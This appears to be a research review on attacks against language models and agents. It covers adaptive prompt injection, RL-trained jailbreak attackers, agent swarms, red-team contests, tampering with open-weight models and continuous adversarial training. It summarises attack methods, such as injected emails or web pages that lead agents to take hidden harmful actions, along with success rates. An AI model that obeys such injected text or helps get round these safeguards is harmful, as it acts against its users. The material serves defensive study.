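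These results are strong evidence against static tests but weaker evidence about how much the price of search matters. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. Successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of only 13 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so running it for longer would have helped little. They believe that several parallel runs would break more of the GPT-5 Mini cases, but they did not test this. They also left out defences in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Most of the attacks could not have worked against those defences, although they suit fewer tasks.

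The failure of the three trained defences is partly an argument for giving defenders a way to search for attacks with less compute. Nasr and colleagues compare these defences with early image classifiers, which became much more robust only when each training step included a search for new attacks. Developers of language models have struggled to do this because the search takes so much compute.

The researchers also compared the search attack with the human contestants on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a defence, a model and a task. The search succeeded on 69% with 800 queries. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, and people as a group needed fewer queries. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search, but a popular model does face hundreds of people. Individual contestants' results were much closer to the search's. Only three contestants attempted all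 29. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Tests in 2026 also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones, though the gap was not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, averaged over several defences on a small open model, the best static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some later defences have resisted adaptive attacks of this kind much better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code inspected each response before the user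 saw it, and let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits a secret that the developer can specify exactly, but a program can't recognise every kind of harmful answer so easily.

### Small models trained to attack

Adaptive attacks don't require a large model. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained freely available models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights to jailbreak GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025. Each attack is a conversation of up to five turns. The attacker reads every reply before it writes the next message, and a judge model scores how fully the reply meets the harmful request. Training then compares several attempts at the same request. An attempt with reward $r$ gets the score

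$$\hat{A}=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

After training, both attackers succeeded on 90% of the requests in one test set. On a second set, the smaller model succeeded on 84.5% and the larger one on 91%. Before training, the smaller model had succeeded on only 27.5% and 37% of requests in the two sets. The larger attacker also succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three models that weren't used in its training. The attackers' skill came from training and not just from a lack of refusals, since a model of similar size with its refusals removed but no attack training succeeded only about 14% of the time against GPT-4.1.

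An attacker who has such a model can reuse it against many targets with little extra effort. But training it requires many exchanges with the target, which the provider may notice.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender together, updating each in turn. The defender was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rather than GPT-4.1. Its training included harmless requests so it could not do well by refusing everything. The attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 85.9% to 21.2% on a set of disguised harmful requests. The model's general knowledge hardly changed, but it answered 88.8% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 99.2%.

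The defender improved less against older public jailbreaks, where the attack success rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The attacker had settled on a narrow range of approaches during training, which may have given the defender too little practice against others. But training against the larger attacker produced a more robust defender than training against the smaller one, so better attacks also helped the defence. When both models started without preparation, the defender soon dominated, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. All these tests of the defender used fixed prompts, and nobody trained a new attacker against the finished model, so the results don't show how well it would resist an attacker that adapts to it.

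### Whether defending is inherently harder

Defences might keep failing because researchers haven't yet found the right method, or because defending is a harder problem than attacking. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved a version of the second claim. Their theorems concern ReLU classifiers, networks built from addition, multiplication by constants and the function $\max(x,0)$. They compare two yes-or-no questions about an input $x$ and the set $B(x,\varepsilon)$ of all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of it:

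$$\text{Attack:}\quad \exists\,x'\in B(x,\varepsilon):\ f(x')\neq f(x)$$

$$\text{Robust training:}\quad \exists\,\theta\ \ \forall\,x'\in B(x,\varepsilon):\ f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x)$$

The attacker has to determine whether some nearby input gets a different label, while the developer has to determine whether some choice of weights gives every nearby input the same label. A network that gives all inputs the same label would always pass the developer's test, so the theorem lets the developer restrict which weights are acceptable.

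Deciding whether an attack exists is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Anyone who claims to have found an adversarial example can prove it by running the network once. Marro and Lombardi show that the problem is also NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Robust training is harder to check, because confirming that a proposed set of weights works means showing that no attack exists. This puts it in a higher class, $\Sigma_2^P$, which contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could also solve any NP problem in a single step. Robust training is among the hardest problems in that class, even for a single input.

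The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, so finding inputs that make a formula true becomes a case of finding an adversarial example. For the developer's harder problem, Marro and Lombardi let the network's weights stand for some of the formula's variables and its inputs for the rest. The developer must then choose weights so that no input makes the formula true.

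The theorem gives limited support to the view that attackers have a structural advantage. Most computer scientists believe that $\Sigma_2^P$ is harder than NP, but nobody has proved it. The theorem also describes the worst case, using networks constructed to encode difficult formulas. Attacking is NP-hard in the worst case too, yet PGD easily fools ordinary image classifiers. Similarly, adversarial training can give useful robustness without solving the general problem. The theorem also doesn't establish how much more computation defenders need than attackers, or imply that cheaper computation favours either side. Marro and Lombardi conjecture that the gap matters in practice. They cite the long record of broken defences and similar pairs of problems in logic, where real solvers find the harder problem much more difficult.

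The theorem applies to defences that training builds into the weights. Marro and Lombardi show that a check run while the model is in use can reverse the asymmetry. Their method, Counter-Attack, attacks every input. If it finds a differently labelled input within distance $\varepsilon$, it flags the original for a person or a slower model to examine. This works because distance is symmetric. If $x'$ is an adversarial version of $x$, then $x$ is a differently labelled input near $x'$, so an exact search starting from $x'$ will find one.

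An attacker can still try a change larger than $\varepsilon$, but the check will flag the altered input unless it and every input within $\varepsilon$ of it get the same wrong label. Finding such an input is harder than running the check, because finding it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete while running the check is only NP-hard.

Exact checks take a great deal of computation. Marro and Lombardi used 45,000 hours of processor time to test about 41,000 combinations of image and network, and none of the networks had more than 80,000 weights. Faster attacks that don't guarantee the best answer took about eight hours on one desktop computer. They overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by only about 2% to 5% on average, but a check that uses them can miss an attack. It also flags genuine inputs that lie close to the boundary between two labels. Because this kind of defence runs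 an attack on every input, more efficient attacks reduce the computation it needs. This defence would be difficult to apply to language models, since there is no agreed way to measure a small change to the meaning of a text.

### Retraining after release

A developer that runs its model as an online service can search for weaknesses before release, keep its attack tools private and retrain the model when someone finds a new weakness. Everyone who uses the service then gets the retrained version.

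OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an automated attacker, alongside several defending models and has not released it. In OpenAI's copy of a public prompt injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. In a 2025 comparison, by contrast, people as a group beat an automated search. OpenAI cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. On similar scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

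Searching for attacks before release is less effective against those the developer didn't anticipate. OpenAI kept some scenarios and kinds of successful attack out of GPT-5.6's training, then tested the model on them. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the category.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when attackers improve and the target model stays the same. In each attack, sixteen copies of an attacking model tried to make an agent use a tool unrelated to its task, such as one that logs blood pressure when the agent was booking a tutoring session. The copies shared notes about what they had tried. The table shows attack success rates within 150 queries for four versions of Google's Gemini, from oldest to newest.

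| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

In these tests, attackers gained when only they upgraded. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted most attacks by models up to its own version, but the next model broke it in two-thirds of cases. Defenders gained overall when both sides upgraded to the same version, with the attack success rate falling from 83% for the oldest model to 13% for the newest. That pattern may not continue, because Gemini 4 Argon is a larger step up than the Flash versions before it. Argon still failed on 34% of tasks when the attacker had all 320 queries.

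Attackers also benefited from experience with a fixed target. In one test, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without a starting list of strategies. It succeeded on 65% of tasks when it kept no record of what had worked, and on 95% when it carried successful strategies over to later tasks.

These rates probably overstate the danger to Google's users. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, and a harmless goal may arouse less suspicion than a harmful one. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded on 6 of 80 tasks within 25 queries.

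Keeping information private gives developers some protection. Gemini 3.8 Flash broke another copy of itself on 39% of tasks when it could read the target's reasoning and on 27% when it could not. Developers may also have access to the strongest attacking models before anyone else. Two leading open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, succeeded on about 3% of tasks against Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 13% when Argon attacked itself. The developers' lead may not last long, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open models only several months behind the best closed ones.

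### Open-weight models

Retraining offers much less protection when anyone can download the model's weights. The developer can publish an improved version but can't change the copies people already have. Anyone with a copy has the same white-box access as the developer, can search for attacks indefinitely without a provider watching, and can alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. It adds that attackers may be able to use open models to find flaws in similar closed models.

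Researchers have so far had limited success in building safeguards that survive such changes. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two of these safeguards in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Simple, low-cost methods that used access to the weights raised attack success rates from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, even the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of further training by an attacker.

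Leaving harmful material out of the original training data was a more hopeful idea, since it had seemed to make models resist tampering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduces that apparent resistance in a model trained on unfiltered data by changing only how the model's weights are represented. The filtering may therefore have contributed little to the resistance.

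Developers could at least measure the problem before release, when they can still decide not to publish the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing modified versions of a model as well as the original, because developers can't rely on filters outside the model once people have downloaded it. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harmful purposes.

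Closed models can have a similar weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that many companies let customers train a closed model further on their own data, and that researchers have removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo in this way. The company can still inspect the data or withdraw the service, which it can't do with a downloaded copy.

Cheaper search adds more to these problems for some attacks than for others. A prompt injection has to work on someone else's copy of the model, with its safeguards intact, so the attacker still has to search for one that works, and can practise on an identical copy. Kurakin and colleagues' attackers succeeded on 99% of tasks against each of three open-weight models without using the weights. Someone who wants harmful answers from their own copy can remove its safeguards instead of searching for a jailbreak, so cheaper search makes little difference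 to them.

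## The case that the cost of search is not what limits attackers

Some researchers think cheaper search makes little difference to most attackers, not only those with their own copy of the model. Besides finding an input that fools the model, someone attacking a deployed system needs an account or some other way in, has to avoid detection, and must turn the model's mistake into money or harm, often without knowing how the system works. If search makes up 5% of the total cost of an attack, making it free lowers the total by only 5%.

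### Easier ways to succeed

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes an early version of this argument. Many papers at the time justified their work with the example of an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could simply knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Similarly, people who illegally stream boxing matches get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Most defences of the period dealt with changes too small to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need such changes and found no convincing example.

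An attacker may not need to alter inputs at all, and can instead submit ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong, which the paper calls the test set attack. Adversarial training can make this easier. An attacker would need to try about 8 unaltered photographs on average to find an error in the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 classifier of Shafahi and colleagues, compared with 20 for the ordinary classifier.

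Crude changes can also defeat a model that resists small ones. Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across handwritten digits and gave the altered images to the classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD. They used no information about the classifier's weights or training data and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, partly disagreed with the others. He thought the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether attackers can easily find and repeat them. An optimised attack such as FGSM is a method that works on most images, whereas a photograph that happens to fool the model is a single lucky find. Search is therefore still useful to an attacker who needs the model to fail reliably.

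### Attacks on systems in use

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of how people attack AI systems in practice. Some of the researchers worked at Meta and at security companies, and they describe the four layers of Facebook's defence against spam:

- The automation layer blocks bots and scripts.
- The access layer looks for fake or stolen accounts.
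- The activity layer looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting much faster than ordinary users do.
- The application layer classifies the content itself, for example to detect nudity or hate speech.

Attacks in research papers usually target only a content classifier, but a spammer has to get past all four layers. The spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked a post, and the same post may get different responses at different times. This system doesn't allow the many quick queries or give the clear feedback that a black-box search needs.

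These obstacles make an attack harder but not impossible. Stein, Chen and Mangla's *Facebook Immune System*, an older account of the company's defences, describes well-funded attackers with skilled full-time staff, compromised accounts and networks of hijacked computers. Such attackers can replace a banned account.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about half of these before they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The attackers had mostly restyled the company's name, blurred or cropped its logo, or left the name out. Nothing suggested that anyone had used gradients, but this is hard to rule out from a finished page. The sample would also have missed the best attacks,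 because it left out pages that the detector was confident were safe.

A 2021 contest shows why the number of queries is a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that the pages got past seven detectors but looked the same to a person. Four teams succeeded with all ten.

| Final rank | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
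| 1 | 320 | Two people, finishing on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finishing on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Automated, probably with little human work |

The winners used the fewest queries because the rules rewarded it, and they relied on expert knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth team made about 30 times as many queries, which probably saved labour. This supports the claim that labour can cost more than search, but it also suggests that attackers can replace labour with search when a system allows thousands of queries.

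Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He said the expensive part for a criminal business is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common signature, rather than the optimisation.

Later work on security software repeats parts of the argument. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns systems that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and usually can't query it, so the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested GCG against a malware detector and found that trying more candidates in each round helped only up to a point. It also suggests that real attackers might try random changes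 instead of using gradients.

### When robustness is worth its cost

If attacks are rare, cheaper search may not do much for defenders either, because adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), work out when the trade is worthwhile. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. If every error costs the same and training is free, the robust model is better only when

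$$z < pA.$$

If a model has 95% accuracy and 1% of its inputs are attacked, making it robust is worthwhile only if this lowers its accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.95 percentage points.

The CIFAR-10 classifier from Shafahi and colleagues lost 7.7 points, so by this formula attacks would have to make up more than 8% of its inputs. The formula assumes that a robust model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs, but this classifier was right on only 45.8% of attacked images, which raises the threshold to about 14%. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.17%.

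Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models and can often manage the risk by changing the system around the model. Loan fraud, one of their own examples, might be an exception. A lender can often recover money from a customer it approved by mistake, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad or laundered it. The fraudster still has to do that work after the model has made its mistake.

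### Prompt injections on the public web

Most of this evidence is older than today's AI agents. An attacker can try to hijack an agent by publishing a prompt injection and waiting for the agent to read it, without an account with the company that runs the agent.

In 2026 Google described how its security teams had searched Common Crawl, an archive of billions of public web pages, for known prompt injections. Most of the early matches were harmless, often research papers or blog posts about prompt injection. According to SecurityWeek, Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove these false positives. The remaining matches included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, efforts to influence search results, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious attacks.

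Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that some pages told agents to delete every file on the user's computer. Google thought these simple instructions were unlikely to work. Most of the destructive examples seemed to come from individual website owners who were experimenting or joking. They did not use the advanced methods in recent research papers, even though those papers are public.

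This fits the view that something other than the cost of search limits attackers, but the scan would have missed some of the best attacks. It checked for known patterns, so it could have missed new kinds of injection. It also excluded social media, and because it used a web archive, it didn't cover private emails or shared documents.

Attacks were also becoming more common. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several websites, which it took as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments.

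### What people achieve when someone pays them

Competitions show what people can do when they have a reason to try and no fear of punishment. The security company Gray Swan runs the largest public ones. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in spring 2025 in which participants attacked 22 models. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest devoted to prompt injection.

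The later contest had 41 scenarios, in which agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. Contestants wrote the text of a marketing email in the inbox to try to make the assistant mark an important deadline reminder as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

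The 464 participants made 271,588 different attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, but beat Opus in only 13. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so participants showed little sign of running out of ideas.

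The prizes came to $40,000, which is about 15 cents per attempt or $4.63 per success. If that money is spread evenly over all attempts, each success cost about $1.70 against Gemini and $29 against Opus. These figures understate the value of the work. If each attempt took one minute, the prizes paid less than $9 an hour, and many contestants presumably took part for interest or reputation. Even so, 15 cents is about 50 times the 0.3 cents that an automated attempt cost in the experiments of Chen, Peng and colleagues.

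Real attackers would have a harder time in some ways. Contestants saw the whole conversation before they wrote the injection and knew which action to aim for. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An attacker who could adapt to the agent's replies over several turns might do better.

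People skilled enough to break AI models also seem to have become scarcer. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the company's first contest, in 2024, contestants broke some open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though a clever contestant could usually succeed within about a day. Models have since become much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

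The contests have still continued. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Another challenge in October offered $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times as much as the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe.

### How limits on attempts limit success

A low success rate protects a model only if attackers can't try very often. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about a 99% chance in 500. A provider that could limit every attacker to 10 attempts would stop most of them without making the model any more robust. The table applies the same calculation to five models from the contest, using the average attack success rate against each.

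| Model | ASR per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 12% | 73% | over 99% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 39% | 99% | over 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 59% | over 99% | over 99% |

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time on one request in ten and never on the other nine. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but 500 attempts per request would succeed for only one request in ten.

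The contest shows the same effect. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If contestants had spread their attempts evenly and each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have beaten the model in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they beat it in only 13. Uneven effort probably explains part of the gap, and differences in difficulty between scenarios probably explain the rest.

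Attackers also learn, which makes later attempts more likely to work. One participant used a template to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation and give it a fake control panel. The participant wrote 63 versions with small changes, which worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of all activity, which means much of the data reflects the habits of a small group. Luck also matters, since an attack that had worked against a model often failed when the organisers ran it again on the same model.

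Detection adds another kind of dependence, because a failed attempt can cost the attacker the chance to make the next one. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and each failure leads to a ban with probability $q$. If the attacker opens a new account after every ban, the average number of accounts needed for one success is

$$1+q\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right).$$

With $p=1\%$ and $q=5\%$, the attacker needs about six accounts and 100 attempts. If an account costs $5 and an attempt 0.3 cents, the accounts cost about $30 in total and the attempts about 30 cents. A tenfold fall in the price of an attempt would save about 27 cents.

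Cheaper search could help this attacker much more if some of it were done on another model. Someone who raised $p$ to 10% by first practising on a downloaded model would need only about 1.5 accounts, or roughly $7. Limits on queries therefore protect a model best when attacks developed on other models don't work on it.

Dziemian and colleagues tested this by running 2,679 successful attacks from the contest against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. Practising on that open model would have helped little against the most robust closed ones. However, nobody had optimised these attacks to transfer, and attacks optimised for that might do better. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models.

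Per-account limits also do less to stop prompt injections. If 1,000 people's agents read the same malicious page and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect five successes without querying the provider. To stop the attack, the provider would have to recognise the page or notice what the agents did after reading it.

### What capable agents could change

The main objection is that these constraints applied to attackers of the past few years and may not apply to future ones. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018, and the phishing evidence dates from 2021 and 2022. Attackers then had to pay people to design attacks, write tools and study each target. Capable AI agents may be able to do that work too, including building a tool that produces varied attacks, the software project that Berlin identifies as the expensive part. The attacking agents that Kurakin and colleagues tested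 already shared notes and devised strategies without human help, and OpenAI's GPT-Red outperformed human contestants on one set of scenarios. According to daily.dev's summary, Google expects prompt injections to grow in scale and sophistication as automation makes attacks cheaper.

Attackers using agents would still need accounts, ways to receive money and access to the target, unless the target was an open-weight model. Heavy automation can also expose an attacker, and Facebook's system checks for it first. It is uncertain how well such checks work against agents that behave like ordinary users, and providers can't block all automated activity when many customers use agents themselves.

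If agents take over the labour, the cost of search will matter more than it does now. Suppose an attack costs $100, with $80 for labour, $15 for accounts and $5 for search. Free search would save 5%. If agents did the same labour for $1, the attack would cost $21, and free search would save almost a quarter of that.

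## Does training on cheap embedding attacks protect against attacks written in text?

Embedding attacks require control of the running model, so making them faster mainly helps people who run the model themselves. When a model is closed, this is one of the few speedups in attack search that help its developer but not outsiders.

Training a model to resist altered embedding vectors, which usually match no token, helps the developer only if the model also resists altered text. That isn't guaranteed. For example, a digit classifier that resisted small pixel changes still failed when Gilmer and colleagues drew lines across the digits.

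### Continuous adversarial training

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses embedding attacks in the inner loop of adversarial training. Its method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), starts from a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ and a safe reply $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that".

The attack adds a vector $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in the request. It repeats the following step ten times to make the harmful reply more likely:

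$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\big),\qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every token } i.$$

Here $f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that the model gives the harmful reply, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The bound $\varepsilon$ limits how far each embedding can move. For the models with 7 billion weights, $\varepsilon$ was 5% to 7.5% of the average length of an embedding.

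The training program then updates the weights to reduce a sum of two losses:

$$\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{safety loss}}\;\;\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility loss}}$$

The safety loss makes the safe reply more likely and the harmful reply less likely when the model is under attack. The utility loss trains the model on ordinary requests $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$, because a model trained only on the safety loss can learn to refuse everything. Training uses seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. Xhonneux and colleagues also weaken each part of the safety loss once it falls below a threshold. Otherwise, training could keep lowering the loss by making the harmful reply ever less likely, and the model would stop answering harmless requests.

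A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary examples. It uses preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another by more than the original model did. CAPO measures this change as

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

and minimises $\big(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\beta$ sets the target. With $\beta=0.25$ the target is $h=2$, which means the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one should be about 7.4 times what they were in the original model. Because the target is finite, the model has no reason to move further from the original once it gets there. The original model sees the request without the attack, since training became unstable when it saw the attacked version.

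### How much cheaper it is

Xhonneux and colleagues compared their methods, CAT and CAPO, with R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published earlier in 2024. R2D2 trains on GCG suffixes. To save computation, it keeps a pool of old suffixes and improves them with five rounds of GCG at a time instead of running a full search. Those five rounds still take 2,570 forward and backward passes per example, while ten steps of the embedding attack take 20, or 128.5 times fewer. Over a whole training run, CAPO used 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAT about 708 times fewer, partly because R2D2 also used larger batches and more weight updates.

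The saving in money is much smaller than the saving in passes. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training a 7-billion-weight model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT. A related method described below used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Pass counts probably exaggerate the difference because a GPU can evaluate many GCG candidates at once.

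Reducing the computation needed for attack search also helps a developer less once they have switched to CAT. By the same pass counts, attack search makes up over 99% of R2D2's computation but only about 53% of CAT's, because most of CAT's training examples are ordinary requests that need no attack. Even an embedding attack that required no computation would therefore cut CAT's total by only about half.

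### The results in 2024

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five small open models on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points of the attack success rate. They attacked the models with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The table shows attack success rates before and after training.

| Model and training method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
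|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

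Robustness to GCG and AutoDAN improved in every model, although none had trained on adversarial text. However, CAT made no difference to robustness to PAIR on Phi-3 Mini and little difference on Mistral.

The embedding attacks themselves seem to have produced the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. With one attack step per example, it fell by 62.5 points, more than with ten steps. They found a correlation of 0.99 between models' resistance to embedding attacks and their resistance to GCG, but the p-value they give fits a sample of only four models.

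The training that made the models more robust also made them less helpful. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, Zephyr fell from 7.28 to 5.51 and Mistral from 6.74 to 5.81. After CAT, Phi-3 Mini answered only 65% of a set of harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story about children", compared with 97.5% before. R2D2 answered even fewer, 42.5%. The protection also doesn't extend to attacks larger than the bound, since embedding attacks of unlimited size still broke every model.

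### How the method has fared since

Dékány and colleagues retrained four models with CAT and attacked them with a wider range of methods. GCG again did much worse after training, but PAIR often did almost as well as before.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, after CAT | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85% | 12.5% | 97.5% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.5% | 7.5% | 67.5% | 70% |
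| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 5% | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 12.5% | 97.5% | 65% |

They also measured the share of requests on which at least one of their attacks succeeded, which is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. For the four CAT models, it was between 67.5% and 92.5%.

A likely explanation is that the two attacks change the text in different ways. GCG adds a suffix to the unchanged request, while PAIR rewrites the whole prompt, for example as a story or a role-play. Training on small changes to the original embeddings may prepare a model for odd tokens but not for a request in completely different words.

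Results for PAIR also vary widely between research groups. Xhonneux and colleagues reported a 10% success rate against their CAT version of Zephyr, but Dékány and colleagues got 42.5% when they attacked the released model. For R2D2, the rate was 60% in the 2024 table and 7.5% in the 2025 one. PAIR's success depends on the attacking model, its instructions and the number of attempts, so neither ranking of CAT and R2D2 is reliable.

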